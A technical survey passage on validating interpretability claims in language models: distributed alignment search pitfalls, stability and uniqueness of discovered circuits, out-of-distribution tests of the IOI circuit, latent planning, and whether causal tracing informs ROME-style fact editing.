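The whole-state effects suggest that "sweet" at layer 2 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, whereas the learned effects alone would suggest that "cherished" matters far more.

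The comparison only measures the size of effects, so it can miss a direction that produces an ordinary-sized effect through the wrong pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, patching the illusory direction and patching the whole state both change the output from 1 to 5. A ratio of direction effect to whole-state effect above 1 doesn't prove that a dormant pathway is involved, either. The residual-stream direction that they validated with several other tests had a ratio of $140.7/123.6$, or 1.14. A location can also contain two real signals that cancel, which makes the whole-state effect near zero even though the model uses both.

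### When the alignment map does the computation

DAS normally rotates the activation space, which is a linear operation. A model might store a variable in a non-linear form, which is a reason to try a more flexible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows how this can go wrong. It considers any invertible map $\phi$ that converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates between prompts and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

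Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every answer from some activation. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and return an activation that leads to the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

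Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI) in randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. An unrestricted map can therefore give a perfect score even when the model has no IOI mechanism.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but the method may then miss information that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, but they found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. A researcher can therefore compare the simplest map that works in the trained model with the simplest that works in a random network. If both need the same complexity, the alignment provides no evidence that training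 created the mechanism.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no training, because they can show that a learned intervention isn't worth running.

1. Patch the whole state at the proposed location, alone and together with other parts of the sentence. If the effect is near zero, look elsewhere or find evidence of two cancelling signals before training anything.
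2. Train a linear direction on many prompt pairs and test it on new names and templates. Run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Try a more flexible map only if the linear one fails, and give it the same random-network control.
3. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect and repeat the patch with attention frozen. If there is an excess, retrain with a loss aimed at the whole-state effect.
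4. If the direction lies in an MLP's neurons, remove the part that the output matrix ignores and rescale the rest to length one. A large fall in the effect is a warning sign, but the fall alone doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.
5. Calculate HPC for the patches that succeeded. Plant a few hidden pathways in the same model, including some that keep every neuron in range, to find out which kinds the test can detect there.

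Researchers should run the last three checks on the final direction, since retraining can change which pathway the direction acts through. If the effect depends on unnatural activity, they can still report that the direction controls the answer, but they should not claim that the model normally uses it.

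## Repeating the analysis and testing whether the answer is unique

A circuit that passes the earlier checks may still come from one run on one set of prompts. We don't yet know whether the method would find the same circuit again, or whether a different circuit would explain the behaviour equally well. A method can keep finding the same circuit even when others explain the behaviour just as well, and it can find different circuits when the analysis is repeated even though the model's mechanism stays the same.

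### Two paths to one answer

Suppose a model has two paths that each copy "Mary" to the output. Each can supply a logit difference of 4, and the model's logit difference is the larger of the two contributions. It is 4 when both paths are running, stays at 4 if we remove either one, and falls to 0 if we remove both.

The answer is overdetermined because two paths cause it and either would have been enough. Removing one path at a time would suggest that neither matters.

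The circuit also can't be identified from faithfulness alone, because a circuit with either path scores 1. Further interventions settle the question here, as they did for nodes A and B in the earlier example, but other cases can be harder. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. That work found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

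Suppose a search method keeps whichever path scores slightly higher, and noise in the prompts makes each path equally likely to be kept. Half of all pairs of runs then return the same path, and the other half return paths with nothing in common, so the mean Jaccard index is 0.5 even though the model hasn't changed. A method that always deletes path 2 first would return path 1 every time and get a Jaccard index of 1, but the circuit still wouldn't be unique.

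### Measuring stability

To test stability, the researcher repeats the whole search, including the choice of threshold, and changes one thing at a time, such as the sample of prompts, the random seed or the sentence template. Researchers usually vary the sample with the bootstrap, which draws a new data set of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats. The measure of stability is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of the resulting circuits.

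That average needs a chance level. If two circuits each keep a random share $p$ of the edges, they have about $p^2$ of all edges in common and cover $2p-p^2$ between them, so the expected index is

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For circuits that keep 5% of edges, this is $0.05/1.95$, or about 0.026, and for circuits that keep 31%, it is 0.18. Circuits for unrelated tasks can also share many edges, so the overlap with another task's circuit is a harder baseline to beat than the overlap with random edges.

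Circuit size also limits the index. If one circuit has 100 edges and another has the same 100 plus 100 more, the index is only 0.5. In very small circuits, a single edge can change the index a lot. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of $5/7$, or 0.71.

### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The table gives the index for each combination and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

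| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Greater-than | not listed | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

On IOI and agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on at least two thirds of prompts, so their instability is better evidence of a failed search than of anything about the model's mechanism. The greater-than results are stronger evidence about the mechanism, because those circuits were fairly accurate and still varied a lot.

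Some of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For plain EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, so edges near the cutoff can easily swap ranks.

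The circuit also depended on the settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two of seven settings returned the same six-edge IOI circuit. The indices imply that each of the other five circuits shared only one or two edges with it. On the greater-than task, a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit shared only three edges but had similar error rates, 20% and 19%. Repeating the analysis with only one of these settings would not have revealed the other circuit.

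On the five combinations that have both results, circuits were more similar across paraphrased data sets (mean index about 0.80) than across bootstrap samples (about 0.43), although other papers cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing a prompt changes the circuit. The comparison is limited because the two sets of runs probably differed in more than wording. The error on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B was 16% in the paraphrase runs and 66% in the bootstrap runs.

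Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets this threshold. The threshold is hard to apply to tiny circuits, since a six-edge circuit fails if one edge changes. The researchers also point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because better estimates or more prompts might remove some of the variation.

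### Whether each template has its own circuit

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* does reduce part of the variation with a better estimator. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. The new method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there. Suppose an activation moves by 0.9 while the gradient is 2, and then by 0.1 while the gradient is 0. CEAP gives $2\times0.9 = 1.8$, but EAP-IG gives $1\times1 = 1$, because it treats the two steps as equally long.

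Circuits still differed between sentence templates under better scoring. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. The researchers also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on the IOI and greater-than tasks. They conclude that templates activate distinct circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

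The high overlap inside each group makes random noise an unlikely explanation. But apart from one steering example, the evidence consists of edge overlap and score rankings. In the two-path model, a small difference between templates could make the search select path 1 for one template and path 2 for another, and the overlap would be zero even though both paths run on every prompt. To find out whether the templates need different mechanisms, we have to run each template's circuit on the other template's prompts.

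### Two mechanisms in one circuit

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses such transfer tests. The first experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uses a data set that combines two tasks that rely on different mechanisms, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then recalls one of them. Every circuit kept the top 5% of edges, and the table shows their faithfulness.

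| Circuit found on | Addition prompts | Entity-binding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. Anyone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So less than half of the addition circuit's edges were in the mixed circuit, yet faithfulness on addition didn't fall, which means many of the missing edges must have been replaceable.

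The same thing could happen within a task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a transfer as failed if one variant's circuit did worse on the other variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit, by a larger margin than resampling the test prompts could explain.

| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
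|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

All three overlaps are about 20 times the chance level of 0.026, and they are so similar that overlap would predict poorly which circuits transfer. The seven pairs in the last row, four on IOI and three on entity binding, are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. All nine pairs of sequence-copying variants transferred both ways, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism.

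To look for hidden mixtures, the researchers grouped prompts by which edges scored highly on each one, then searched for a circuit in each group. In a mixture of IOI and sequence copying in GPT-2, every group contained only one task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the groups' circuits clearly separated the two variants in four cases, compared with two for random groups. On the other pairs, the grouping wasn't consistently better than random. Grouping can help researchers find a second mechanism, but they still need the transfer test to confirm it.

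### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target. All the words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that sampled words according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

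The table shows the average share of edges kept, the chance overlap from the formula above, the overlap between circuits, and the circuits' accuracy.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
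| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Relative to chance, circuits were less stable in the smallest model than in Pythia-1.4B. The smallest model had the highest raw overlap, 0.80, but this is only about four times chance for circuits that large, while the 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B is about 27 times chance. Within each model, circuits from different bands overlapped less than repeats within one band, but the difference, though statistically reliable, was tiny. Most of the disagreement between bands also appeared between repeats of the same search.

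The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M. Edges that appeared in only one condition rarely recurred, and 1% of them appeared in all three repeats.

Another test started with the core of edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on that band's own prompts and 73.3 points on the others. Across models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band's own prompts. These similar gains are less striking because they equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuits. The added edges therefore seem to include some that several bands share, which would be expected to help several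 bands.

Swapping internal states is better evidence because it doesn't depend on ACDC. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. In models with more than 70M parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits had more edges and included most of the common-word circuits' edges. Their repeat of the study on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, since rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four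 of the five models.

### Whether the test could have found a difference

A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the method couldn't have detected them. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs.

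The same ACDC procedure separated the rules in all six models. Circuits overlapped by 0.79 for the same rule and by 0.21 for different rules, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas adding the edges specific to one frequency band gave most of the benefit on another. The control shows that the tests detect a clean split between heads and MLPs, but not that they would detect two mechanisms that share many components in a pretrained model.

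The frequency study did find a small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared with zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that resampling created it. But zero ablation also reduced the circuits to near-chance accuracy in models of 410M and above, leaving little to compare. The advantage wasn't significant with mean ablation, though it was larger in Pythia-1B, at about 7 points. Slight specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible.

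### Scoring edges or whole components

How we score a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges intact, while source-level scoring keeps intact every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level scoring keeps the other 199 intact as well.

In Pythia-1.4B, the core of edges common to all conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level, and source-level scoring raised it by 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. The core is deliberately incomplete. The full Pythia-1.4B circuits already scored 88% at edge level, so source-level scoring could raise their accuracy by at most 12 points.

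Source-level scoring also cannot distinguish circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently. This is fine if the claim is only about which heads matter, as it is for the published IOI circuit, but not if the claim is about connections.

### Guaranteeing stability and shrinking the circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits with guaranteed stability. The procedure randomly deletes examples from the data set, runs any chosen search method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if the runs select it consistently enough and excludes it if they consistently reject it. Otherwise, it makes no decision and leaves the component out.

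If each example has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion and the required level of agreement is $\tau$, then with 99.9% confidence every firm decision would stay the same after any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With the paper's default settings for images, $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is only 1. To reach 59 with the same $\tau$, the procedure would have to delete about 99% of the examples in each run, so it needs a large data set.

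Anani and colleagues ran most of their tests on image classifiers, but they also tested GPT-2 small. On IOI, the certified circuit and an ordinary EAP-IG circuit both had perfect accuracy, but the certified circuit used 13% of the model's edges and the ordinary one used 30%. On greater-than, the certified circuit needed 1% instead of 4%. When they repeated the search on shifted data, certified circuits generally had higher overlap, but the main results for that test cover only images.

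The guarantee doesn't imply that a circuit is unique. In the two-path model, a search that always returns path 1 would get a certificate for path 1. If the search instead picked a path at random with equal probability, each path would appear in half the runs, the procedure would leave both out, and the certified circuit would not work at all. It therefore makes sense to examine what the procedure left out as well as what it certified.

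*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model so that its circuits become small enough to check exhaustively. Each round cuts the lowest-scoring edges, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. Nineteen of the resulting circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset, and eleven of those had no smaller subset that still worked.

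An ordinary circuit from the original model contained a median of 100% of the condensed edges, compared with 8% for an equally large random set of edges, so the condensed edges weren't arbitrary. Replacing the heads that fed the output with others from the same layers reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance. But these tests compare a circuit only with its own subsets and with arbitrary replacements, so a search for the best alternative might still find one that works. Senthil Kumar also notes that the three random seeds test stability rather than uniqueness.

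### When different circuits mean different mechanisms

The studies disagree less once we compare edge overlap with transfer.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Chance overlap | Do they work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 0.01 | Mostly, but less well from common to rare |
| Task variants that transfer both ways | 0.54 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Task variants that transfer neither way | 0.45 | 0.03 | No |
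| Copying and memorised rules | 0.21 | 0.14 | No |

Circuits with an overlap of 0.37 largely transferred, while others with 0.45 did not, so no overlap threshold could separate these cases. The low overlap between templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* is a good reason to run a transfer test, but it doesn't show that the templates use different mechanisms.

A researcher comparing two kinds of prompt should first repeat the search within each kind. If circuits from different kinds overlap as much as repeated circuits from the same kind, there is no structural difference to explain. Otherwise, the researcher should test each circuit on the other kind of prompt, using edge-level scores and circuits of equal size. If both circuits fail on the other kind but work on new prompts of their own kind, different mechanisms are the most likely explanation, especially if larger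 circuits fail in the same way. If both work on the other kind, there is no reason to propose a second mechanism, as long as neither search used a mixture of the two kinds.

Success in only one direction was the most common result among the task variants. It could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or just that one circuit has more edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed a 20-point gap in Pythia-1.4B to the difference in edges. Comparing circuits of the same size would test that explanation.

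Transfer can't help when two circuits already work on the same prompts, like the pair of IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap that Chen and colleagues found. The researcher can instead ablate the edges unique to each circuit in the full model, first separately and then together, as in the joint ablation test for backup heads. If the behaviour survives either ablation alone but not both together, the model has two routes. If ablating one circuit's unique edges destroys the behaviour while the other circuit is intact, the other circuit isn't an independent backup in the full model, even though it works when everything else is ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run this test, so their results show that many circuits can represent one computation, but not whether the model contains several independent routes.

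## Testing the mechanism on new prompts and through edits

Researchers usually find and score a circuit on prompts from one template. Even if they hold some prompts out, a good score only shows that the circuit works on other prompts from that template. A claim about the mechanism also implies what the model should do on other kinds of input, and some of those implications may be false.

### Fixing predictions in advance

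Before running the model, the researcher writes down the new prompts, the result the mechanism predicts, the result a rival explanation predicts, and how large a difference would be needed to choose between them. Otherwise it is easy to keep the explanation by adding an exception after each unexpected result. For IOI, where the proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, the list might look like this.

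| New prompts | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, such as "handed a drink to" | The same heads have similar effects | Other heads take over |
| Names missing from the original prompts | The Name Movers copy them just as well | The circuit works only on familiar names |
| Conflicting cues, with the repeated name first | The model outputs the second name | The model outputs whichever name came first |
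| Both names repeated | The model gets worse or fails | Performance stays the same |

The last row is the most informative because most explanations of a success also predict success on similar prompts, but few predict a particular failure.

### When the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design such a test. They added a sentence that repeated the right name, so that both names occurred twice, and GPT-2 small did worse. As a control, they added a third mention of the wrong name instead. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 0.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% originally, so adding a sentence did not by itself hurt performance.

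That confirmed the direction of the prediction, but the model still usually got the answer right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) looked into why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their prompts added "Mary was happy" between John and Mary going to the store and John giving someone a drink. The table shows the logit difference for the full model, the published circuit, and a new circuit for each type of prompt.

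| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Published circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When the prompt mentioned each name twice, the model still gave the right name about eight times the probability of the wrong one. The published circuit did even better, although its supposed algorithm had no way to choose between two repeated names.

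The test procedure itself ensured that the circuit would suppress the wrong name. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the wrong name, because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. Mean ablation removes the paths from every other word, so the circuit detects only the wrong name's repetition and suppresses that name. When both names are repeated, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between them in the full model but strongly favours the wrong one in the circuit, a difference that the original prompts could not have revealed.

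The new circuits use all 26 original heads and add 10 or 20 edges from the extra mentions of the right name. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but not for the three-step algorithm, which can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. They found a partial clue in head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. The model does better when the first name is the right one. They also found the new circuits using the new prompts, so the circuits' scores on those prompts are not predictions. A fair test of the head 2.2 explanation would need another set of sentences.

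Later work suggests that such predictions should specify the prompt format. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by format. In mGPT, a multilingual model, some signals were shared by several languages and others were specific to one.

Mechanisms can also predict when a model will be wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) checked whether the variables a mechanism needs were present inside the model, and used their values to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this worked better than using features chosen without regard to their causal role. The tasks included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction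 following.

### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

Researchers can also look for failures that nobody predicted. In an early example, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. They ranked the pairs by the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, then examined those with the highest divergence.

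In the original tests of IOI, the two prompts differed only in the people's names. Here the place and the object could differ too. The table shows that this made a large difference, although it should have made little because the proposed mechanism uses neither the place nor the object.

| Circuit | Mean KL, matched pairs | Worst | Mean KL, any pair | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
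| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

In the worst IOI case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". In the corrupted prompt, Daniel gave a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden, and "them" is a sensible ending for that sentence. The circuit had probably picked up the corrupted prompt's answer from the components outside it. The circuit therefore failed to isolate the task, but this doesn't show that the Name Movers work differently from how Wang and colleagues described them.

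The matched pairs are harder to dismiss. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model favoured "Stephen" and the circuit favoured "Jacob", by a wide margin.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Grouping all the prompts by object also showed especially large errors for these two. But the data had only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball. Since the idea came from these results, it needs a test on new objects, with a prediction that "rose" will cause larger errors than "hammer".

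The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The largest errors came from pairing a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01, as we would expect if the corrupted year still had some influence on the circuit's output.

The search covered only a sample of prompts, so the largest possible error may be bigger than the one it found. A random sample can still put an upper bound on how common larger errors are, as it does for low-scoring components. With about 300 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of prompts give a larger error than the worst one found. The million pairs don't count as a million independent tests, since each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same templates.

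### Testing whether a model plans a word ahead

A model that writes "an accountant" may have chosen "accountant" before writing "an", or it may have chosen "an" first and then found a word to fit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling the first case planning. The model must have an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write that word. The same representation must also cause it to write suitable text beforehand. A representation of "Austin" in a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" would fail the second condition, because the next word, "is", doesn't depend on it.

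One task tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it.

The researchers looked for features that were active before the article and associated with the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts where it had failed. Boosting random active features didn't help. Freezing the other features shrank the effect considerably, so the planned-word features work largely through later features that promote the article.

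Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that "a" is the default, so the model needs a plan only to override it. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If they are right, features for a word like "teacher" should start to matter in a context where "an" has become the default.

A second task, which required models to choose "is" or "are" before a number, gave similar results. Small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer to choose the verb. The test failed in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the noun. No model chose "la" on more than 60% of the prompts that needed it, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect.

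Rhyming couplets were a harder test because the planned word comes a line later. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features met the first condition.

To check the second condition, they removed the last word from both the line written under this intervention and the model's original line. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the altered line should have made that rhyme easier to produce. With the new rhyme features still boosted, the model produced the rhyme about equally often after either line. The intervention had changed the line's wording, but there was no good evidence that the new wording prepared for the rhyme, so checking only whether the text changed would have given a false positive.

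A few features did seem to support planning over shorter distances, for example by leading the model to write "in the" before "night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, at most about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it. The results support planning one word ahead on some English tasks, but not planning across a line.

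They also repeated an earlier kind of probing experiment, in which a probe predicts which animal will appear in the next sentence of a story. In Llama-3 8B the probe did well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6–0.7 in nearly every layer. But when they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from another story, every model tested produced that story's animal less than 10% of the time. The information may also be present at earlier tokens, which the patch did not change, but the probe's success was not evidence of a plan at the last token.

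### Tracing a fact and editing it

We can also test a mechanism by changing the model's weights. If we know where a model stores a fact, it seems we should be able to change the fact there. Meng, Bau and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after locating facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupted GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". It then restored the activation at one token and layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs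 recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs at most 1.6.

Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The neuron activations $k$ at the end of "Space Needle" are the key, and $Wk$ is what the table returns. Gradient descent finds a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}k}$$

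where $C$ describes how the keys vary in ordinary text and helps protect other entries. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_*$. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, which is roughly where tracing had pointed. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared each fact's tracing effect with the success of its edit, using 652 facts in GPT-J. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

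Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures, and for editing methods whose success varied more. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit, like the trace, started from a noisy subject and was meant to recover the right answer.

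### Whether the trace is wrong

This result may mean that causal tracing doesn't find where the model stores a fact. Its noise may distort its results, as it did on IOI, and the peak can move when the wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching change more of the components that extract an answer than of those that look up the fact, and argues that this makes the edits less robust.

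Hase and colleagues prefer the alternative interpretation that tracing identifies which activations carry the information when the model recalls a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact.

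Later results mostly fit this second reading. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited biographical facts in GPT-2 XL. Accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with one fixed layer, and 0.69 with layers chosen by causal tracing. They picked the fixed layer on the same facts, which favours it. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle tracing site in four newer models. The best layers for editing overlapped with it but didn't match exactly, so they chose layers by trying them. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), by contrast, layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.

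The two readings are compatible, because tracing can identify a broad region that matters for most facts and still be too imprecise to pick a layer for a single fact. A fact can also be editable from places that don't store it, so Hase and colleagues' result doesn't show that the trace is wrong. A more direct test would be to train a new fact into one known layer and check whether tracing finds that layer.

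### Which edits count as support

A successful edit alone is very weak evidence that a behavior is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and a standard steering method worked much better on those than on random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

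Researchers therefore need to compare theproposed location with others, giving edits elsewhere the same number of parameters and the same amount of training, and report how often those edits succeed. If editing the proposed location works clearly better, or needs a much smaller change, that supports the claim. The support is stronger if the advantage is largest for the facts with the largest tracing effects, a pattern Hase and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

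The edit should also work on prompts that were not used to train it. ROME in GPT-2 XL succeeded on 96% of rephrased prompts. However, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reported much lower scores on tests of symmetry and synonymy, which check whether the edit still holds when the relation is reversed or replaced with a synonym. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits work in only one direction. These results support claims about associations between particular words better than claims about facts.

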